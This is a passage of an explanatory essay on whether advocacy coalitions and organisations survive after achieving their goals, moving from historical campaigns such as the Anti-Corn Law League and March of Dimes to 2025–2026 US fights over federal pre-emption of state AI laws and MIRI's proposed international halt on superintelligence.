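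Successors replaced 61 of these organisations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or joined them. Only about a fifth of the 561 ended without passing on their work in one of these ways. But the 61 replacements are also evidence against the strongest form of the maintenance-cost argument, because governments evidently often find it worthwhile to found a new organisation instead of repairing the old one.

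International organisations end more often in periods of upheaval. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. *What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Size and importance seem to protect organisations somewhat. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones.

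Organisations with broad remits survived better than those with narrow ones, as one would expect if general assets help organisations last. Those with more members also lasted longer, although this may be because successful organisations attract more members. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor, which makes NATO an unusual survivor. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to end, and when they did, another organisation often took over their work.

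### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a technical agreement whose members adopted a second goal after largely achieving their first. Governments signed it to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2016 they had eliminated roughly 98% of the chemicals it controlled, although the ozone layer would need decades more to recover.

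Manufacturers had replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol. India and several other countries objected, partly because climate change already had its own treaty. After seven years of argument, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to cut HFC use by more than 80% over about thirty years, with later deadlines for developing countries.

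The protocol already had expert panels, a fund that had collected more than $3 billion to help developing countries comply, and officials in almost every country who regulated the same industries. Building all this for HFCs alone would have been slow and expensive. These assets were only partly general, in Wallander's terms. They suited HFCs because the new goal involved much the same companies, products and equipment as the old one, but they would have been far less useful for cutting emissions from power stations.

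Low cost was one reason for the change. Another was support from some chemical companies, which had developed substitutes for HFCs and stood to sell more of them, much as some CFC producers had stood to gain from selling HFCs.

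## What single-issue campaigns do after they win

Campaigners for a law or a cure face different dangers than wartime allies do. Most are volunteers and donors who can leave whenever they like. What they win, such as cheaper bread or a vaccine, usually benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to help, so the partners have little to divide except credit. A campaign that has won is therefore much more likely to lose its supporters than to be attacked by a partner. Keeping its organisation may cost less than replacing it, but that still takes money, and most donors no longer have their original reason to give.

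### Zald and Ash's prediction

In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash predicted that movement organisations with specific goals would be more likely to vanish after success than those with broad ones. They also expected organisations set up by other organisations to vanish more often than those with their own ties to individual supporters.

Some people take part mainly for the cause, while others also come for company and a sense of belonging. Zald and Ash also thought that groups that offered company, and tried to change individuals more than society, were less likely to vanish. They expected groups that demand a lot of their members to last longer than groups that demand little, and to be more willing to take on new goals. Sociologists call adopting a new goal after meeting the old one "goal succession."

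A sociable organisation can move to a new goal that few of its members would have joined for, because members who enjoy each other's company need less from the goal itself. Suppose a volunteer takes part only if the benefits are worth at least 8 to her, given the time and effort involved. She values helping the cause at 6 and the company of other volunteers at 3, so she takes part. After the win only the 3 is left, and a new goal would have to be worth at least 5 to her to keep her. A volunteer who values the company at 7 would stay for a new goal worth only 1.

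### The Anti-Corn Law League

The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which protected British landowners and kept bread expensive. Manufacturers and other free traders founded the Anti-Corn Law League in Manchester in 1839, and Richard Cobden and John Bright became its best-known leaders. Parliament voted to repeal the laws in June 1846. On 2 July the League met in Manchester and suspended its operations.

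The members also authorised their leaders to revive the League if anyone seriously tried to restore the duties. They did so in March 1852, days after Lord Derby's protectionist government took office, and supporters pledged tens of thousands of pounds. The government gave up on grain duties, the House of Commons voted overwhelmingly for free trade that November, and the League closed again. Restarting it was easy because its leaders and donors were still active and knew each other, but it would probably have been much harder after twenty years.

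The League's supporters agreed on little besides grain. Cobden went on to campaign for peace and lower military spending, and Bright for giving more men the vote. In 1857, after both had opposed a war with China, Bright lost his seat in Manchester, the League's home city, and Cobden lost in Huddersfield. If the League had adopted peace as its next goal, it would probably have lost many of the people who had funded its grain campaign.

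### The suffrage movement after 1920

The Nineteenth Amendment, which barred American states from denying the vote on account of sex, became law in August 1920. Carrie Chapman Catt, president of the largest suffrage organisation, the National American Woman Suffrage Association, had proposed a successor in 1919. The association's members founded the League of Women Voters in February 1920 to educate new voters and lobby for legislation. The League attracted only a small fraction of the two million members the association had claimed.

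It still had some early success. In November 1920 it joined other women's organisations in a lobbying committee, and a year later Congress agreed to fund health care for mothers and infants. Politicians had feared that women would vote as a bloc. By 1929 they had seen that women did not, and Congress let the programme lapse.

The smaller and more militant National Woman's Party, led by Alice Paul, met in February 1921 and chose a different goal, ending all remaining legal inequality between the sexes. The movement's first goal, the vote, was still far from complete for Black women in the South, whom officials kept from the polls, but the party declined at the same meeting to take up their cause.

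In 1923 Paul proposed an equal rights amendment to the Constitution. The League of Women Voters and the women's trade unions opposed it because it threatened laws that limited women's working hours or guaranteed them a minimum wage. Many of their members had spent years campaigning for those laws. Paul's supporters replied that the laws kept women out of better jobs. The League did not support the amendment until 1972, the year Congress sent it to the states.

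The former partners thus fell out, though peacefully, and opposed each other for about half a century. They had been on poor terms before they won. Paul's group had broken with the larger association by 1914, and the two quarrelled over tactics such as picketing the White House. But the dispute over labour laws was new. It concerned what equality should mean, a question both sides could leave open while they were demanding the vote.

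### The March of Dimes

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. People called it the March of Dimes, after its fundraising drive, and it later adopted that name. By the time a vaccine arrived, it had more than 3,000 volunteer-staffed chapters, which kept half of the money they raised, according to EBSCO.

The government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine on 12 April 1955, and by 1957 polio had fallen by 85% to 90%. Donations for polio fell too. On 22 July 1958 Basil O'Connor, president of the foundation now called the March of Dimes, announced that it would turn to birth defects, among other conditions. According to the foundation's own history, he had been preparing the change for five years, so he began about two years before the vaccine was licensed.

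The change nearly failed. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* describes how the foundation at first made its mission too broad and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after narrowing its mission to birth defects. That goal probably worked better because, like the old one, it concerned sick children and offered donors the hope that research would find a way to prevent the illness. In 1959 the foundation also hired Virginia Apgar, a physician famous for her test of newborns' health, who became its most popular spokesperson.

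The resemblance between polio and birth defects was partly misleading. A vaccine could prevent polio, but birth defects are many disorders with many causes, and no single discovery could end them. The foundation had replaced a goal it could achieve with one it could pursue indefinitely. An open-ended goal helps an organisation survive, but this doesn't show that survival was O'Connor's motive, since there was plenty of useful work to do.

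### Freedom to Marry

Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win same-sex marriage nationwide, which the Supreme Court granted on 26 June 2015. Wolfson immediately said that "the right thing to do is shut it down" and that this had been the tentative plan for months (WCLK, 2015). By October the group had closed its Washington office, stopped taking donations online and begun to lose staff, some of them to other nonprofits that wanted their experience (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015). It closed for good in early 2016.

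Wolfson's reason was that he had created the group as a campaign for one specific goal (Associations Now, 2015). The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had formed to overturn California's ban on same-sex marriage, announced its closure less than six weeks after the ruling, according to The Fight's *The State* (2015). Gay-rights organisations with broader aims carried on and turned to other problems, such as violence and discrimination. Zald and Ash predicted this pattern, and the comparison is fairly good because all these groups belonged to the same movement and won on the same day.

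Because the campaign had closed, it could not help defend its win when it came under threat in 2022. That year, when the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should also reconsider its ruling on same-sex marriage. Congress responded in December with a law that requires the federal government and every state to recognise existing same-sex marriages. Other organisations lobbied for the law, so the movement could defend its win without the campaign.

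### How well the prediction does

| Organisation | Reason to expect closure | Reason to expect survival | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Corn Law League | One set of laws to repeal | Many subscribers of its own | Closed within days, revived briefly in 1852 |
| National American Woman Suffrage Association | One constitutional amendment to win | Local branches and a very large membership | Continued as a much smaller body with broader aims |
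| March of Dimes | One disease to defeat | Thousands of volunteer chapters | Adopted a new goal |
| Freedom to Marry | One legal right to win | Few local members' groups | Closed within a year |

All four organisations had specific goals, so specificity alone cannot explain why two continued. Whether an organisation had local volunteer groups explains more. It helps account for the two survivors and for Freedom to Marry, but not for the Anti-Corn Law League, which had supporters all over the country and closed faster than any of the others. Zald and Ash do not weight their predictions, just as Walt does not weight his causes of alliance collapse, so when the predictions conflict, either outcome fits.

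The March of Dimes is also a weak test because Zald and Ash probably had it in mind. The sociologist David Sills had studied its volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, which e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes as still relevant. The leaders' intentions may have mattered as much as anything in the table. Cobden and Wolfson wanted to stop once they had won, whereas Catt and O'Connor had each planned the next stage before the first was over.

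Four famous cases cannot show how often campaigns close after winning, because campaigns that close leave fewer records. Suppose 100 campaigns win and 80 then close. If historians can find good records for 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the closed ones, they will know of 18 survivors and 8 closures. Their records will suggest that 69% of winning campaigns survive, but only 20% do.

Freedom to Marry left more records than most campaigns that closed. Dallas Voice reported that it gave its archives to Yale University, arranged an oral history project at Berkeley and built a website to pass on its lessons. A residents' group that stopped a road and then held no more meetings would have left a few newspaper stories at most. There is no full list of campaigns comparable to the one researchers have of international organisations.

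### When an election looks like a victory

Supporters can also leave because they think the campaign has won when it hasn't. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American antiwar movement brought together pacifists, socialists and many ordinary Democrats who disliked President George W. Bush. Democrats took control of Congress in the 2006 elections, and Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008. The protests shrank, even though Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan.

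Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas investigated why in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). They collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and interviewed 40 of the movement's leaders. The table shows how the crowds changed during Obama's first year, as reported in *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), the University of Michigan's account of the research.

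| Share of protesters | January 2009 | November 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 37% | 19% |
| Members of third parties | 16% | 34% |

Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend, which helps explain why they stopped coming once Republicans were out of power. Without them, the movement's largest and broadest coalition collapsed, and smaller, more radical groups increasingly acted on their own.

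The figures do not show that Democrats caused the whole decline, because other protesters left too. The largest protest in the study, in January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people, while those of October 2009 drew only hundreds, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011). Over the same period, the Democrats' share fell from about half to roughly a fifth. If the later crowd numbered 500, the number of Democrats fell from about 50,000 to 100 and the number of other protesters from about 50,000 to 400, a drop of more than 99% in both groups.

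Some of them may have left because the Democrats did. Good Authority's review of Heaney and Rojas's later book adds that many of the movement's leaders were themselves Democrats and were reluctant to fight their own side, and that without a steady income nobody could keep organising large rallies. But people also had reason to stay at home because one of the two wars seemed to be ending. In November 2008 the United States had agreed to withdraw from Iraq by the end of 2011.

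The coalition was also in trouble before any election had gone its way. Its two main organising bodies, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, ended their alliance in September 2005, and nobody quite agrees why, according to Inside Higher Ed. The researchers surveyed people at protests, so they could not ask those who had stopped coming for their reasons. The best-supported conclusion is that Democrats left at a higher rate than others after their party won, although the war continued.

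Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* blames partisanship for the antiwar movement's decline. Heaney and Rojas's comparison with other movements is less discouraging about party ties. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009, was closer to a political party than the antiwar movement was and achieved more, while Occupy Wall Street kept further from parties and achieved less. A party can supply a campaign with members and money very quickly, but it can withdraw them just as quickly.

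The same thing could happen to more recent protests. In UConn Today's *Study* (2025), a protest researcher says that dislike of Donald Trump united the participants in that June's "No Kings" demonstrations. An election that removes the target of such a negative coalition may satisfy many of its members, whatever the next government does.

### Lobbying coalitions of unlike groups

Organisations as well as individuals join forces for a single issue. A business association and an environmental charity may back the same bill and oppose each other on the next. Such partners are harder to coordinate, and each risks its reputation with its own supporters. But Junk (2019) explains in *When Diversity Works* that they can show policymakers that groups with different interests all accept the same proposal.

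Whether diversity helps a coalition win depends on how much attention the issue gets. *When Diversity Works* found that, across 50 issues in five European countries, diverse coalitions were more successful on prominent issues, while coalitions of similar groups were more successful on obscure ones. This may be because politicians worry more about broad support when the public is watching.

American research has produced similar findings. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said that coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group, had much more influence on federal agencies. Coalitions that merely crossed party lines had no such advantage. Among more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, committees favoured those with backers from a range of industries and causes over those with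 many backers of the same sort.

These results may overstate what diversity achieves, because groups that differ find it easiest to agree on proposals that few people oppose, and such proposals would often pass anyway. On the other hand, coalitions may look less effective than they are if weak groups are more likely to seek partners. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) studied about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at EU level, and found that those worried about their influence or survival were more likely to form coalitions. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (2025), which surveyed American state lobbyists, only partly supports this explanation. Facing powerful opponents was the best predictor of how many coalitions a group joined, but the groups that joined the most also considered themselves more powerful.

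There is less evidence on how long such coalitions last. The state survey covered more than 2,000 lobbyists, who reported belonging to both short-term and long-term coalitions, usually with ten members or fewer. Pagliari and Young, in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, found that formal lobbying coalitions in the European Union were more durable than looser ties between groups that only shared information.

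The longest record comes from the US Supreme Court, where groups can jointly submit a written argument in a case, called an amicus brief. Christenson and Box-Steffensmeier's *Why Amicus Curiae Cosigners Come and Go* follows 167 organisations that signed at least one such brief in every decade since the 1970s. It counts two groups as partners in a decade if they signed a brief together in that decade. About half of the partnerships of the 1970s reappeared in the 1980s.

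That means groups that had worked together before were more likely than the average pair to do so again. The best-connected organisation of the 1980s, the American Civil Liberties Union, worked with 54 of a possible 166 partners, or 33%. Every other group had fewer, so the average pair's chance of being partners in that decade was below 33%, and probably far below it because most groups had only a few partners.

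The earlier partnership may not be the cause of the later one. Two civil-rights organisations will keep taking the same side whether or not they enjoyed working together the first time. Christenson and Box-Steffensmeier expected a shared field of work to matter mainly for starting a partnership, but found that it also helped to maintain one. This suggests that groups from different fields are less likely to work together again. Even well-matched groups have a reason to keep their distance, since each needs to look distinctive and claim credit to attract its own supporters.

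The sample probably makes partnerships look more durable than they usually are, because it leaves out every group that disappeared or stopped signing briefs for a decade. The full database holds more than 15,000 organisations. The analysis also does not separate partners who won their case from those who lost, so it cannot show whether winning together makes a second coalition more likely.

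## Political coalitions over AI regulation

The American groups that stopped a federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025 had to decide quickly whether to join forces again, because supporters of the ban brought it back within months. Groups that win a campaign together usually have more time to make that decision.

Federal law overrides state law in the United States, so Congress can stop the states from regulating a subject. This is called pre-emption. By 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI. The states enacted 131 AI laws that year, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many technology companies wanted a single set of national rules instead.

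### Who opposed the ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In June a Senate committee proposed tying the ban to federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, warned in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that the wording could remove many kinds of state technology law without replacing them with federal rules.

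The ban was so broad that very different groups had reason to oppose it. AI safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate the most powerful models, because Congress had not done so. Child-safety groups wanted state rules on chatbots and social media. Unions wanted limits on how employers use AI, and performers wanted protection against imitations of their voices and faces. State attorneys general and lawmakers of both parties wanted to keep their powers. Populists on the left and some on the right, such as Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, objected to the power of large companies.

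The ban nearly survived in a weaker form. In late June Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with the ban's main Senate supporter, Ted Cruz, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. She withdrew from the deal a day later, after other opponents objected that the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

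That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they could no longer save it. At least one important opponent, Blackburn, was also willing to accept pre-emption conditionally. She said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as a children's online safety law.

### What they did when the ban came back

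By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again promoting pre-emption of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

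In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the plan "Mad Max for the AI industry" (MacKenzie, in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, rejected the plan the same day.

Opponents kept winning in Congress but had setbacks in some states. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that a Republican AI safety bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over Colorado's main AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*,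 2026).

These federal proposals were easy to reject because they offered opponents very little. On 4 June 2026, two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered them more. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

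The draft offered safety groups much of what they wanted, but several of the best known opposed it. ARI, Encode (another AI safety group) and their partners had already collected thousands of signatures in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against pre-emption. ARI also ran advertisements there, and claimed that the draft put state laws protecting children, artists and civil rights at risk (MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). The draft's exceptions appear to contradict that claim, unless courts were to read them narrowly. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states said they feared that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

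On 23 July Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to an *ICYMI* from Trahan's office. The table shows how some critics of the June draft responded to the bill.

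| Critic | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Ran advertisements against it | Welcomed some changes but still objected to the pre-emption |
| Encode | Campaigned against pre-emption | Called it a step in the right direction |
| Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI | Thought it would do more harm than good | Called it the best AI safety bill so far |
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Opposed it | Backed it |

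Bullock's change of mind suggests that the scope of pre-emption mattered. In July, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI in *Congress Should Do Something*, but judged it net-negative because of its sweeping pre-emption. He praised the bill when its pre-emption was narrower. Trahan's office collected his praise and Encode's in *What They're Saying*, so these are the reactions the sponsors wanted people to see. None of the organisations quoted there was a union.

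In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the private auditors meant to oversee companies might take years to establish. The July bill's pre-emption was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no expiry date and so could last much longer.

The November 2026 elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At a panel on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, nor the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within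 a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Whether the alliance has outlasted its goal

The Senate's vote is a poor test of whether a coalition survives success, because it removed one clause from one bill and Congress remained free to pass the same clause later. The alliance's goal, like deterrence, therefore required continued effort. Its members had good reason to stay together in 2026 because the threat had returned, as it did for the Anti-Corn Law League in 1852.

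The alliance also has no membership list, so whether it has lasted depends partly on whom one counts. Encode, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Young People's Alliance signed a joint letter with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that welcomed federal action but not at the expense of state authority. All three also signed a March 2026 letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project, that criticised a House bill on children's online safety as too weak. The partnership looks stable if one counts only these three. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, signed the March letter but not the joint letter with Common Sense Media.

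The March letter is evidence that some members found a second purpose. Encode joined parents' groups and a teachers' union on a bill that had little to do with catastrophic AI risks. In July 2026, the same union and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both supported a bill to let people sue over harm from chatbots, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). This looks like the start of renewal, but it could also be ordinary cooperation between groups that already cared about children.

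This case is a better test of whether partners will settle separately with the other side. Unlike the wartime Allies, the opponents of pre-emption are not publicly known to have promised not to. ARI and Encode still rejected the June draft, although it met some of their demands. In July they disagreed over the terms of a bill that both thought had improved, but this did not amount to a falling-out.

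Whether the coalition lasts can be properly tested only if the threat disappears, for example because Congress guarantees the states' powers. Trahan's November outline is a step toward such a guarantee, but she has not released the full text. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

While the opponents of pre-emption were trying to stop a law, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tried to get a similar range of people to agree on what they wanted. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters, none of whom knew who else was coming. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the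 organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January 2026, but the official text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26–28 January.

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Early signatories included Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By late November, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, according to the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

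The signatories are more than a negative coalition, because many of the declaration's 33 principles are positive demands. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. They want operators to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, companies to test chatbots before release for risks such as suicidal thoughts, and executives to face criminal penalties if they are responsible for certain serious harms.

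Those at the meeting agreed easily, and 94% of them approved even the least popular position. But the organisers had chosen the guests, and nobody had to give up one demand to get another. The official text also commits signatories only to "the spirit" of the principles. None of the 33 principles mentions state laws or pre-emption, so the declaration gives no guidance on the choice that Congress put to many of the same groups three months later.

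The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a signatory linked to the main American union federation, published a separate statement alongside the declaration. The institute supported the five general headings but also called for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. A safety group could sign the declaration without supporting any of these additional positions.

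### Whether breadth helps or gets in the way

The organisers argue for a broad coalition mainly because it would have more power. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would worry if other unions, religious groups and political opponents joined it. Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do better on prominent issues supports her view. AI is now a prominent issue, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

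Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks broad coalitions have drawbacks. In *A Coalition For The Future*, written after a 2025 conference in Berkeley, he supported a "grand bargain" in which safety groups would get federal rules for the most advanced models and companies would get broad pre-emption of state laws. Few people he spoke to there would have refused to enact it if they had the power, but the two sides deeply distrusted each other.

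The June draft was close to that bargain. In *The Flood*, Leicht says he thinks safety groups rejected it because they expected better terms if they waited, as public concern was growing and states were passing stronger laws. He also points to the alliance they had formed with child-safety groups, unions and populists to defeat the 2025 ban. Most of those partners would never give up state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk, so the alliance was good at blocking bills but hard to redirect towards a deal. Leicht acknowledges that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that politicians who want to try a new compromise will now expect to face attack advertisements for it.

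Suppose safety groups gain 5 units of benefit from the new federal rules in a deal but lose 1 because the deal removes state laws. Child-safety groups and unions each lose 3 and gain nothing.

| | Safety groups | Child-safety groups | Unions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pre-emption | +4 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Narrow pre-emption | +4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +3 |

With broad pre-emption, safety groups gain 4 but the alliance as a whole loses 2. Safety groups should accept it only if they value their partners' future help at less than 4. With narrow pre-emption, they could offset their partners' small losses by supporting a children's bill or a labour bill, which would leave everyone better off. The alliance may therefore be able to accept narrow pre-emption even if it cannot accept broad pre-emption.

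Something like this happened in July. The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption in seven weeks, and Encode and Public Knowledge became more favourable. Leicht himself called the new bill "actually worth going for". This supports the safety groups' bet that the terms would improve. But child-safety groups and unions, the partners whose refusal matters most to Leicht's argument, have not clearly endorsed the bill.

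Under the new terms, companies may also still face different rules in different states if stricter state laws survive, as they would in Trahan's November outline. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the industry's real aim is a consistent national approach. A bill that requires no concessions from the alliance may offer too little to the companies and Republicans whose support it needs.

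Passing a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, while 41 senators can usually block one. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to pass a bill and eleven to override a Trump veto. A broad alliance is therefore even more valuable for passing a law than for stopping one, provided that its Republican members want the same law.

Leicht's remedy is more separate safety groups, each with its own allies. In an earlier essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he argued that a group that wins over unions by sounding sceptical of technology may lose the trust of officials concerned with national security. Separate groups could each approach a different audience without damaging one another. The history of Humans First gives him some support. In March 2026 it held a meeting of Trump supporters and left-wing activists in a New York church hall. A month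 later it relaunched as a conservative group, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

Leicht also gives the main argument against splitting up. Democrats are likely to lead on technology regulation, and none of them can build a majority against unions and child-safety groups, so safety groups should stay close to those partners. November's election strengthened this argument. Separate groups could also be easier to play off against each other, since a sponsor would need to satisfy only one of them to claim the support of safety advocates.

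### Agreeing on a measure or on a word

The idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons, helps explain when broad agreement survives the drafting of a law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for judges who agree on a verdict but not on a general theory of law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied it to AI policy, where some researchers concentrate on present harms and others on long-term risks. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their separate views.

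The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a less solid kind of coalition, which he calls a conflationary alliance. Its members use the same word for different things, and each benefits from the support the word attracts. They have little reason to define it, because some of them would then learn that they are supporting something other than what they meant. Critch's main example is "consciousness". He asked about thirty people what they meant by it and got more than a dozen different answers.

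An incompletely theorised agreement should survive drafting if the measure is specific. Removing the ban in 2025 was about as specific as a measure can be, because senators only had to delete a clause. A rule that chatbots must not claim to be human is nearly as clear. A church might support it to protect human relationships, a union to protect jobs and a safety group to prevent deception, but all three could accept the same text. They would be more likely to disagree later over cases the text did not cover, such as a chatbot playing a human character in a game, because each group's reason for supporting the rule suggests a different answer.

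A conflationary alliance should run into trouble once someone drafts legal definitions, and "safety" is an obvious candidate for dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast, the June draft counted a risk as catastrophic only if an AI model could foreseeably kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, for example through a cyberattack. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would not qualify. Safety groups and child-safety groups could both campaign for "AI safety", but this definition covers only what safety groups usually mean by it.

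The partnership could survive separating the two meanings if each can have its own law. Fiefia suggests such a division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks and the states keeping children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill moved towards this division, but the boundary between federal and state responsibilities was still disputed. ARI feared that a clause aimed at state laws on catastrophic risk might also affect laws that protect patients and consumers.

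Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that are "more protective" than the federal one, so someone must decide what counts as protection. Schruers points out that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. A child-safety group may consider an age check more protective while a privacy group considers it less so, even though both opposed the original ban.

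## A coalition of states against dangerous AI

An American law cannot stop a laboratory in China from building the systems that AI safety groups fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to act together. Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI researchers drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The agreement aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction.

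### Why MIRI compares the halt to a wartime coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, the kind states form to defeat an urgent external threat. Governments would have to make heavy sacrifices and work with a rival, and MIRI thinks they would if they saw superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as the Nazis. Winston Churchill had long opposed communism, but he backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941.

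MIRI imagines a future in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. It does not claim that governments already hold these views. Some companies and states would still want the wealth and power that superintelligence might bring. MIRI thinks threats would not deter all of them, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. MIRI expects this to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of American output.

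MIRI considers nuclear nonproliferation a less suitable comparison. Nonproliferation mainly keeps weapons from spreading to more states and to terrorists, whereas the halt would also bind superpowers and large companies. The halt would cover research as well as training, so a violator would have to hide both. MIRI also doubts that governments could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands while the leading systems kept improving. MIRI would still borrow some nonproliferation methods, such as export controls on chips and monitoring of computing power.

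A halt to building superintelligence is harder to agree on than nuclear nonproliferation. The nuclear powers could support nonproliferation partly because it let them keep their own weapons. A halt would demand the most from the countries closest to building superintelligence.

### Whether such coalitions last as long as the threat

MIRI writes that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does." The table lists MIRI's seven historical examples and what the former rivals did later.

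| Coalition | Rivals who joined it | What they did later |
|---|---|---|
| Against Persia, 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | Athens ended the alliance in about 462 BC, and they were soon at war |
| Against the Ottomans, 1571–73 | Spain and Venice | Venice made a separate peace in 1573 |
| Against Russia, 1854–56 | Britain and France | They stayed at peace for the rest of the century |
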